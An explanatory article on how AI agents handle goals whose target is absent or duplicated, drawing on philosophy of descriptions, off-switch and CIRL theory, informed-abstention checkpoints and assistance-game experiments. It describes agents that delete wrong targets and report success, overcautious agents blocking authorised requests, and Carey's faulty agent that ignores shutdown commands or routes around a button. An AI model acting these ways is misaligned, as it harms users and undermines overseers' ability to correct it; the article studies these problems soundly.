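# When an AI Agent's Goal Is Ambiguous: Stopping, Asking or Acting on the Best Interpretation

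## Goals that match no target or several

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly proposing actions, such as shell commands, file edits or calls to online services. Software runs each action and returns the result to the model. People often describe the thing they want an agent to act on ("the bad commit", "last month's invoice") instead of giving its exact name. Sometimes the description fits nothing, or fits several things. The agent then has to stop, ask the user, or act on its best interpretation, and there is no general agreement on which it should do.

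A user might tell an agent to "delete the old preview database". Developers set up preview databases to try out changes before customers see them, and these databases tend to pile up. If the agent lists the databases it can reach and finds exactly one old preview database, it can delete that one. But it may find no preview database, perhaps because a colleague already removed it, or it may find three old ones.

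The target of an instruction is what the user means it to refer to, usually an object but sometimes a person, a state or an outcome. A target is *absent* when nothing in the agent's environment fits the description, and *duplicated* when more than one thing fits but the user meant only one. If a user asks an agent to delete "the database" when there are three, and would be happy for all three to be deleted, the instruction is sloppy but its target is not duplicated. An agent that deletes a database other than the one the user meant has taken a *wrong-target action*.

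*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on incomplete instructions, separates ambiguity, where several readings are reasonable, from missingness, where the instruction leaves out a key requirement. A goal that matches several targets is a kind of ambiguity, but a goal that matches none fits neither category well, because the instruction may be clear and complete even though the thing it describes does not exist.

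*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 69 kinds of routine software operations, such as deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. The wording of the requests varies along three axes: how clearly the user states the action, how uniquely the user identifies the object, and how far a mistake would spread. When the object is unclear, the user says something like "the old one" and several candidates match. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all the wordings, so the intended object always exists. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about goals that match several targets, but it provides no evidence about goals that match none.

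### What the word "the" commits the user to

Philosophers were arguing about failed descriptions long before anyone gave instructions to software. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness. A sentence of the form "the F is G" asserts that there is one and only one F, and that it is G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) gives the logical form as:

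∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx)

Russell read "the F is G" as claiming that there is an F, that there is at most one, and that it is G. If F is "old preview database", the first claim is false when no such database exists, and the second is false when there is more than one. Russell counted the whole statement false in either case. His standard example was the king of France, who does not exist, so every statement of this form about him is false.

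P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that hearers do not react this way. If someone announces that the king of France is bald, we would normally answer with something like "What do you mean?" rather than "That is false", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* puts it. On Strawson's view, the speaker presupposes rather than asserts that there is a king, and when the presupposition fails, the statement is neither true nor false.

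Russell was not persuaded. In 1957 he imagined a country that bars from office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. He thought an atheist who took office by saying he did not consider this false would look rather shifty. Intuitions also vary with the example, and "the present king of France cleans my swimming pool" sounds plainly false. Strawson came to doubt that short formal arguments could settle the matter.

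An agent doesn't need to decide whether Russell or Strawson was right, because both were analysing statements, and a command is neither true nor false on either theory. But they agreed that a speaker who uses a phrase like "the old preview database" is committed to there being one such database, and this applies to commands too. Their disagreement suggests two different replies when there isn't one. An agent guided by Russell's view would report that a condition of the task has failed because there is no old preview database. An agent guided by Strawson's would suspect that the user has an outdated picture of the server or uses different names for what is on it, and would ask what the user had in mind.

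Counting matches is also harder than the formula makes it look, because the count depends on context. Someone who says "the table is covered with books" means a particular table, even though the world contains many. If the user has spent the whole session on one project, and only one of the three preview databases belongs to it, that database is probably the only match.

A user may also misdescribe the target. Keith Donnellan argued in 1966 that speakers use descriptions in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with "the murderer of Smith is insane". A detective looking at the body may mean *whoever* killed Smith, while a spectator in court may mean the man in the dock, and may get that across even if he is innocent. In the case of the absent database, if the user means "whatever old preview database we have lying around", then finding none means there is nothing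 left to do. But the user may have a particular database in mind and have misremembered what kind it is, in which case the right database is on the server under another description. The same mistake can make a single match misleading, because the one database that fits the words may not be the one the user was thinking of.

### Why picking the best match hides the fault

The best interpretation of an instruction is the reading to which the agent gives the highest probability. An agent that always acts on it follows this rule, where C is the set of candidates:

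t* = argmax P(t | instruction, context), for t in C

The rule returns a candidate whenever C is not empty. Suppose the server holds two databases, neither a preview database, and the agent rates their fit to the description at 0.02 and 0.01. Rescaled to sum to one, these scores become 67% and 33%, which makes a poor match look like the probable target. With three real preview databases, the scores might be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the rule returns the highest-scoring one just as it would if that database had scored 0.98. In both cases the output is only a database name, which doesn't show how poor the match was or how narrow the lead.

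Two additions fix this. The first is to include "none of these" among the candidates, since it is also a hypothesis about what the user meant. In the example of the absent target, it would receive the remaining 0.97 and have by far the highest score. The second is a rule that the agent concludes "cannot tell" when no candidate's score leads by enough. The required lead depends on how much worse a wrong deletion would be than asking a question. Neither addition helps if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong.

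Gottlob Frege, whose theory Russell was attacking, stipulated a referent for descriptions that would otherwise lack one, so that every description denoted something. "The King of France" denoted the empty class, and "the only son" of a man with ten sons denoted the class of all ten. Russell called this "plainly artificial", though he granted that it might not lead to any logical error.

Some database commands behave much as Frege proposed. In SQL, the standard query language, a DELETE statement removes every row that meets its condition, and if no row does, it succeeds and removes nothing. Programmers decide in advance which behaviour is safe, and they can require exactly one match. In Django, a common framework for building websites in Python, the `get` method raises one error when no row matches and a different error when several do, while the `first` method returns the first match.

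An agent can get past such checks because it usually chooses a target before the software receives a command. The command that deletes a whole database takes an exact name. It fails if no database has that name, and two databases on one server cannot share a name. So once the model has turned "the old preview database" into `preview_march`, the command is valid and runs. The server receives only the name, so it cannot detect that the user's description matched three databases.

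The same gap affects checks built for agents. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) discuss a user who says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. They propose a checkpoint before each tool call, part of which verifies that every required field has a value. That would catch a blank employee number but would not, by itself, catch the number of the wrong Sarah. The model may well supply a wrong number. In the logs that Ji and colleagues examined, agents facing an unclear target inferred a plausible object from what was nearby and acted on it without confirming.

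### The possible responses

An agent that does notice the problem has more choices than stopping or guessing. For the preview database they look like this:

| Response | No database fits | Three databases fit |
|---|---|---|
| Look further | Check the deletion log and the other accounts the user works in | Check age, last use and project for each |
| Halt | Report that no preview database exists, and stop | Report that three fit, and stop |
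| Ask | "I found no preview database. Did you mean `staging_copy`?" | "Which of these three do you mean?" |
| Act and state the assumption | Delete the nearest match and say that its label differed | Delete the oldest and say why |
| Take a reversible first step | Disconnect the nearest match but keep its data | Disconnect the oldest but keep its data |
| Act silently | Delete the nearest match and report success | Delete one and report success |

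An agent can combine these, and looking further often comes first. That may not settle the question, though. The agent may well learn from a deletion log why a target is missing, but the server may hold no record of which of three databases the user meant. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to run one limited check and, if that does not resolve the doubt, hand the decision to a person, along with what it tried and what remains open.

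Halting here includes giving a reason, because without one the user cannot tell a careful stop from a crash. An agent fails silently if it stops without any sign of trouble or reports a wrong deletion as a success. Stating its assumption avoids this, but if the agent does so only after an irreversible deletion, the user learns of the mistake too late to prevent it. Disconnecting a database before deleting it leaves time for a correction, provided that nothing important was using it.

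Ji and colleagues sort the runs in which an agent took no action into three groups. An agent *asks* when it poses an answerable question about the target, the scope or the user's intent. It *refuses* when it explicitly declines or aborts without asking. It *defers* when it only analyses, plans or reports a dry run, or otherwise stops without a clear question. Halting as defined above could count as refusing or deferring, depending on how the agent words its last message.

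They also offer a reason why agents ask about an unclear target more readily than about a vague purpose. An agent that sees three databases can ask which one is meant, but a vague purpose gives it nothing so definite to ask about. This explanation is plausible when several targets match the goal. It fits less well when none does, since the agent may have no list to offer and must ask a more open question.

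### Questions, permission prompts and refusals

A question about meaning differs from a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action the agent has already chosen. A user who is asked "Which of these three databases do you mean?" learns that there are three. A user who is asked only "Delete `preview_march`? Yes or no" doesn't learn this, and may well say yes if they assume there is only one. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, an agent that lacks information should ask for exactly that information, while an agent that lacks authority for a step with serious consequences should state the step and its effects and ask for approval.

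A precise permission prompt can still expose a wrong target if the user reads it. Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, so the prompts seldom stop an action. Ji and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. The users were not necessarily careless, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine.

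Permission prompts usually come from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs its actions and passes its questions to the user. A harness can require approval for every deletion without interpreting the user's instruction. But in most agents, the model has to read the instruction and compare it with the databases on the server to detect that a description fits three of them.

Refusing on ethical grounds is also different from stopping over an unclear target. An agent that refuses on ethical grounds judges the task harmful or wrong, and more detail about the target may not change its answer. An agent that stops because it finds three preview databases has no objection to deleting one and would go ahead once it knew which. Benchmarks of over-refusal, which count how often models decline harmless requests, are therefore little help in judging whether a pause over an unclear target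 was justified.

Developers can influence which response an agent chooses. The most direct way is through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. For example, a developer might write that the agent must confirm the name of any database before deleting it. Training on human preferences influences the choice earlier and less visibly. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind those people prefer, which may be a confident, finished answer rather than a clarifying question.

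## The case for stopping or asking

The case for stopping or asking is that a wrong guess can do more harm than a delay. If an agent is asked to delete a preview database and three fit the description, stopping to ask which one delays the user by a few minutes. Deleting the wrong one may destroy the data permanently, and the user may not find out until somebody needs it.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who defend this position at length, add that agents work in many steps and that later steps build on early guesses. An agent might delete the wrong database, then remove the settings that pointed to it and tell the team that the clean-up is finished. Each later step makes sense given the first, but makes the mistake harder to fix. Small doubts also add up, since an agent that makes five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, gets all five right only about 77% of the time. A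 chatbot can hedge a guess in its next sentence, but by then an agent has already changed something.

They also object that the agent is making a decision that belongs to the user. When three databases fit "the old preview database", the user hasn't said which one to delete. An agent that picks one decides for them, usually without recording that there was a choice. Someone who reads the log later will find a valid deletion command and no point at which a person could have objected. On this view even a lucky guess is a failure, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want developers to count such guesses before they cause harm.

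### Informed abstention

Their proposal, which they call informed abstention, is a pause that blocks the agent's next action, names what is missing and leads to a specific recovery step. The task stays open, so this is different from a refusal. What triggers the pause is a requirement of the operation, such as a field that a payment tool needs, rather than a general feeling of low confidence in the model. The pause also leaves a record of what was missing and what happened next. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

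| Gap | What the agent lacks | Recovery step |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Information that the operation requires | Ask for exactly that information |
| Verification | Confirmation that the situation is as it assumes, or that its last action worked | Run one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority | Approval for a step with serious consequences | State the step and its effects, and ask for approval |

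A duplicated target is a specification gap, but an absent target is harder to classify. It may start as a verification gap, because the agent should check that it searched in the right place, and become a specification gap if the target is still missing after the check.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test includes a fuller version of the request to give Sarah a bonus, this time for $500. The staff records contain Sarah Jones, a junior analyst, and Sarah Smith, a senior engineer, and the payment tool requires an employee number and a reason. In the published trace, a check in the harness stops the payment and reports that both fields are missing and that the employee number could be either woman's. Once the user supplies them, a second check stops the payment because nobody has approved it. After the payment, a third check reads the ledger up to five times to confirm that a new entry appeared.

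The first check exposed the ambiguity only because the agent had left the employee number blank. If the agent had supplied a reason and Sarah Jones's number, only the request for approval could have stopped the mistaken payment, and only if the user noticed the wrong surname.

### What the preliminary test found

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the checks on 144 simulated requests in personnel work and server administration. In 120 of them, the agent lacked something it needed, so the right response was to pause. The other 24 were controls in which the user had supplied everything and explicitly approved the action. They ran seven models under three conditions. They count the models as seven families, although the models come from four developers. In the baseline, the system prompt included an instruction to work efficiently and the words "Do not delay." In the prompt-only condition,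 it included advice to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. In the checkpoint condition, the harness also enforced the three checks.

The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of hazardous requests on which the agent paused or the harness blocked it. The second is the percentage of authorised requests that the agent carried out without asking further questions. Both are rounded.

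| Model | Baseline | Prompt only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

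With the checks in place, the rate on hazardous requests was between 87.5% and 91% for every model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remainder to agents that declined on their own before calling a tool, so the checks never ran. If that is right, few of those cases ended in a harmful action, but they left no structured record of why the agent stopped.

The checks also get in the way of people who have done everything asked of them. Usability with the checks was 75% to 92%, which means that between two and six of the 24 authorised requests used as controls were still blocked or met with another question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the checks raised the number of authorised requests held up from two to six. Written advice alone reduced usability far more for some models. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 authorised requests at baseline and only one after the prompt advised caution.

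Part of the recovery under the checkpoint condition may come from a difference in the prompts rather than from the checks. The checkpoint prompt included an instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed, which the prompt-only condition lacked. The sample of 144 requests also contains only 24 originals, with five paraphrases of each, so the controls probably amount to about four distinct tasks.

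Only 36 of the 120 hazardous requests had specification gaps, while 54 tested whether the agent would act without approval. The results give one combined rate, so they don't show how well the checks handle a duplicated target. They also don't cover missing targets, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian kept names of non-existent employees and servers out of the requests.

### Why letting the user decide is worth something

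*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general argument for asking. It examines when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, the robot has an action in mind but is unsure how much the action is worth to the person, a value written here as u. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

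Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows u and chooses rationally, they allow the action when u is positive and stop it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

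E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So if waiting has no drawbacks of its own, it is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the person.

Suppose an agent is about to delete `preview_march` and thinks there is an 80% chance that the user meant this database. Deleting it is worth +10 if that's right and −30 if it's wrong.

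Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

Letting the user decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the user's veto prevents, so deferring is better as long as interrupting the user reduces the value by less than 6. If the agent were 99% sure, deferring would have an expected value of 9.9 and acting 9.6, so deferring would be better only if the interruption reduced the value by less than 0.3. The theorem holds at any level of confidence, but a confident agent gains little from asking.

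Halting for good is worth 0 in this example, less than acting. The result therefore supports asking, but supports halting only where the user is likely to read the explanation and reply. It also understates the value of a good question, because the person in the game can only approve or veto. If the agent asks which database the user means and the user names the right one, the deletion is worth 10 in every case, and asking beats acting by 8. If no database fits, the user may have nothing better to name, and the value of asking stays near 8.

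The person has to be good at deciding, too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model an imperfect person as one who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

where a larger β means more errors, and errors are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 10, the user in the database example would allow the right deletion 73% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. Asking would then be worth about 5.6, still well above 2. But a user who approves every prompt without reading it brings the value of asking back down to 2, the same as acting, and the interruption is wasted.

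*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. When the person can be wrong, deferring is one of several choices that could be best.

Making an agent doubt everything doesn't increase this benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less valuable to the person, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. An agent with dozens of possible targets could therefore become much less useful if it were too cautious.

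Their model also makes the person's decision the only source of new information. A real agent may be able to read a deletion log, and could then resolve the ambiguity without asking anyone. But an agent can't always infer a goal from what it observes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal for two goals, an assistant that infers the person's goal from their behaviour can remain uncertain which goal is right, even if the person acts perfectly. If a user would have typed the same words for either of two databases, and both were equally likely beforehand, both databases remain equally likely however long the agent studies the words.

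### When the agent is wrong about its own uncertainty

The off-switch result assumes that the agent's probabilities are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it must infer.

In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error in the reward function makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the person loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever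 the person does.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. This is worth 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9. This fix fails if the agent can find a route that avoids the button.

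Carey notes that wrong prior beliefs could cause the same trouble as a wrong reward function, and wrong beliefs are the more important problem when the target is unclear. Suppose the agent deleting `preview_march` is 99.9% sure of its choice when it should be 80% sure. It will value the user's veto at 0.03 instead of 6, and will skip a question with a penalty of 1. An agent that never noticed the other two databases will see no value in asking.

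This is an objection to relying on the agent's own calculation. It doesn't weaken the case for asking, but it suggests that something other than the agent's confidence should sometimes make it ask. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when other parts of the system are faulty. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put their checks in the harness for a related reason: hostile text can get a model to ignore its instructions but can't switch off a check that runs outside the model. Such a check still covers only the conditions its designers thought of. A rule requiring approval for every deletion will catch an overconfident agent, but one requiring only a valid database name won't.

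### When the user knows less than the agent

The person in the original game knows everything the robot knows. This is rarely true when an agent has just read through a server. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an agent serving a perfectly rational person may do better by sometimes acting without asking.

Their example is a user who wants some files deleted. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has obtained code written for one version or the other, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

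| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" without describing the code, a user on version 1.0 would lose 1 on average by saying yes, so they say no. A user on version 2.0 would gain 2 on average, so they say yes. This policy is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The agent accepts a small loss when legacy code fails on version 2.0 because always asking would lose the larger gain on version 1.0.

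The problem arises because the question gives the user so little information. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, there is again a best policy in which it always defers. If the agent in the example asked "This is modern code. Shall I run it?", the user could choose correctly in all four cases, and always asking would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. When the target is unclear, this is a reason to list the three databases and when each was last used, rather than only ask for approval to delete one.

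Passing on only some of what the agent knows is less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that always waits hardly ever does so once it is allowed one additional message. Giving the person more information can also make the agent defer less. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, and they assume that feedback is free. They cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original off-switch result also depends on that assumption.

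### How often an agent must ask to avoid irreversible mistakes

The off-switch game covers a single decision. An agent that works for months makes thousands, and even one irreversible mistake may be unacceptable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions in a row and can ask a mentor at any point to show what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the agent never observes how risky its choices were. The aim is that, as T grows, the agent's chance of making all T decisions without a catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of decisions it asks about shrinks.

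Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the agent can't infer the right action in one region from the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions, and the risks of those guesses add up.

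They escape this result with two assumptions. The first, called local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there, then for some constant L:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the agent uses the mentor's advice from situation x′ in situation x, the loss is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable.

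The agent then takes the action it has learned if the mentor chose that action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning. As T grows, its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both go to zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee from avoiding disaster to doing the job well. They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Trial and error can't help, since the first trial may be the last that matters, but a mentor can point to the right one. With n the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds for avoiding catastrophe grow as follows:

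Shortfall against the mentor: T^(−1/(2n+2))

Number of questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million decisions and n = 1, the second expression gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of decisions. For n = 10, it gives about 530,000, or more than half. These figures show how the bound grows with n, but they aren't predictions of how many questions a particular agent would need to ask. Still, an agent that reads whole servers and long conversations works with far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that it could soon stop asking.

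The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. An agent that matches a careless administrator will delete the databases the administrator would have deleted. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

Both assumptions may not hold when the target is unclear. A server with one old preview database and a server with three may look nearly identical, and the agent will ask only if its measure of similarity treats them as different. The theorems also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same situation always gets the same answer. But a user may type "delete the old preview database" on Monday and again on Thursday, with the same three databases on the server, and mean a different one each time. If the agent can't see anything that distinguishes the two days,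 Monday's answer doesn't tell it which database the user means on Thursday, and it has to ask again.

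## The case for acting on the best interpretation

Every instruction leaves some details open, so an agent that stopped whenever it found one would rarely get started. "Delete the old preview database" doesn't specify whether to take a final backup, or whether to remove the database's user accounts as well. Most users never think about such details and would accept any sensible choice. People who favour acting on the best interpretation say that delegation is meant to spare users these decisions, and that a user who has to settle every detail in advance might as well do the job themselves.

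Following an instruction literally isn't always cautious. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a household robot. Someone who asks it to clean the house also wants it not to break anything, but is unlikely to say so. A robot that considers only what it was told may knock over a vase to reach the dust behind it.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) suggests that there is a limit to how much fuller instructions can help. In its experiment, which covered 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because models had trouble following long, complex instructions. The researchers also left some requirements out of the prompt and checked whether the model's output met them anyway. It often did, which is encouraging for agents that act on an interpretation. But the results were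 inconsistent, and performance on unstated requirements was more likely to get worse after a model update.

### How listeners recover what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate with so few words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, someone who is asked "Could you close the door?" usually closes it rather than answering "Yes". Grice argued that hearers can work out such unstated meanings because they assume the speaker is cooperating with them. His maxims for cooperative speakers, listed in the handout *Grice's System*, include avoiding ambiguity and giving as much information as the conversation requires and no more.

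A user who follows these maxims and says "the old preview database" must think those words are enough to identify it. If the server holds three preview databases, the agent can look for one that the words would be enough to identify, such as the only one in the user's project. But if all three belong to that project, a cooperative speaker who remembered them all would probably have named one. The user may have forgotten the others, so the agent can't assume the user chose "old" to tell the three apart.

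Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built this kind of reasoning into a program called CLIPS. In one of their examples, a person in a maze of locked doors asks for "the red key" when several keys are red. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and has mentioned only part of it. It updates its beliefs about the goal and the plan from the person's movements and words, roughly as follows:

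P(goal, plan | movements, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(movements | plan) × P(words | plan)

A language model estimates the last term, the probability that a person with that plan would use those words. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible.

Weighing all the readings differs from picking the most likely target and acting as if it were certain. Suppose an agent gives `preview_march` a 40% chance of being the right database and the other two 30% each. If a correct deletion is worth +10 and a wrong one −30, deleting `preview_march` has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14. An agent that weighs all the readings won't delete it, even though it is the best single guess. The agent may still do something useful, such as backing up all three.

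Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in the maze puzzle and in a household simulator, where a person might put three plates on a table and ask for "the forks and knives" without saying how many. CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than both GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images, and a program that followed instructions literally. Its conclusions also closely matched those of human raters. These results are good evidence that context can resolve an ambiguous request, but they don't show that interpreting is better than asking, because CLIPS had no way to ask.

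### Reading before changing anything

An agent can find most of the context it needs, including what the user chose last time, by reading, without changing anything. Looking in the wrong place usually wastes only a few seconds. Reading can slow a busy server or expose private files, but an agent should usually do it before asking the user.

The environment can also contain evidence of what people want to keep. Rohin Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that a place where people have been acting already reflects their preferences. An unbroken vase on a table suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. Similarly, if someone has been paying for daily backups of one preview database, they probably want to keep that database.

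Shah found this kind of evidence particularly good for learning what should stay as it is, which people tend to leave out of instructions. Used alone, it creates what he calls a status quo bias, making the present state of the world look like the best one. An agent that relied only on this evidence would never delete anything, so it has to combine the evidence with the user's request.

A draft can also reveal what the user wants. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) note in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that people often have to specify a task before training begins, when they know least about what information would help the agent. When people explain goals to each other, they keep communicating as the work goes on and respond to what they see. A user who struggles to define "old" may see at once that a draft deletion script wrongly names `preview_march`. The draft should also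 list the databases the script would keep, or the user may not realise there was a choice.

### Assistance games

The formal version of this argument comes from assistance games, the family of models to which CIRL and the off-switch game belong. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the person and the robot share the person's reward and try to maximise

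E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the person and the robot, and γ determines how much weight later rewards get. The person knows θ, which stands for what they want, and the robot has to infer it. The robot has a reason to watch or ask only when what it learns about θ would help it act better later.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which also has Shah as its first author, compares this approach with reward learning, which is more common. In reward learning, as Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, one part of the system works out what the person wants, and another part then acts on the result. An assistant in an assistance game does both at once, so it can start work before it knows the whole goal.

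In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. A reward-learning system can't make this plan because it has to finish asking questions before it starts to act.

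An assistant of this kind also asks fewer pointless questions. A robot trying to learn all of Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if Martians landed, but this assistant would ask only if a landing seemed likely. It can also learn by watching, so if Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without being told.

Shah acknowledges that the paper describes ideal agents and doesn't explain how to build one. But an ordinary agent can follow the pie-crust plan. If the agent finds three preview databases while the user is in a meeting, it can back up all three, check which programs depend on each, and write the deletion script so that the user only has to fill in the name.

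### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistance games could work with more than 10^400 possible goals, when earlier experiments had used fewer than 20. The test took place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person can see the plan of a house, while the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

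PPO, a standard training method, produced assistants that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this was because most of the assistants' early attempts were wrong, so the clearest lesson was to stop building. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

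They first tested the assistants with a simulated person, using houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human assistant, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

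The participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. It had acted on a guess and learned from the person's reaction what the plan required.

Minecraft is a favourable setting for this policy because mistakes are easy to see and undo. If a right block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, an assistant with probability p of placing the right block has an expected score of p − (1 − p), so placing it beats doing nothing whenever p is above 50%. With the values used for the preview database, deleting beats doing nothing only when the probability that deletion is right is above 75%. The experiment doesn't show how acting compares with asking, since this assistant couldn't ask questions.

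More recent theory also depends on quick feedback. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but the assistant sees the reward after each one. In practice, an agent may get no feedback for months after deleting the wrong database.

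### Acting and stating the assumption

An agent can also act on its best interpretation and tell the user what it assumed, for example, "I took the old preview database to be `preview_march`, which has had no visitors since spring." Some developers instruct agents to work this way in their system prompts. The user gets a result without answering a question first and can still correct the agent.

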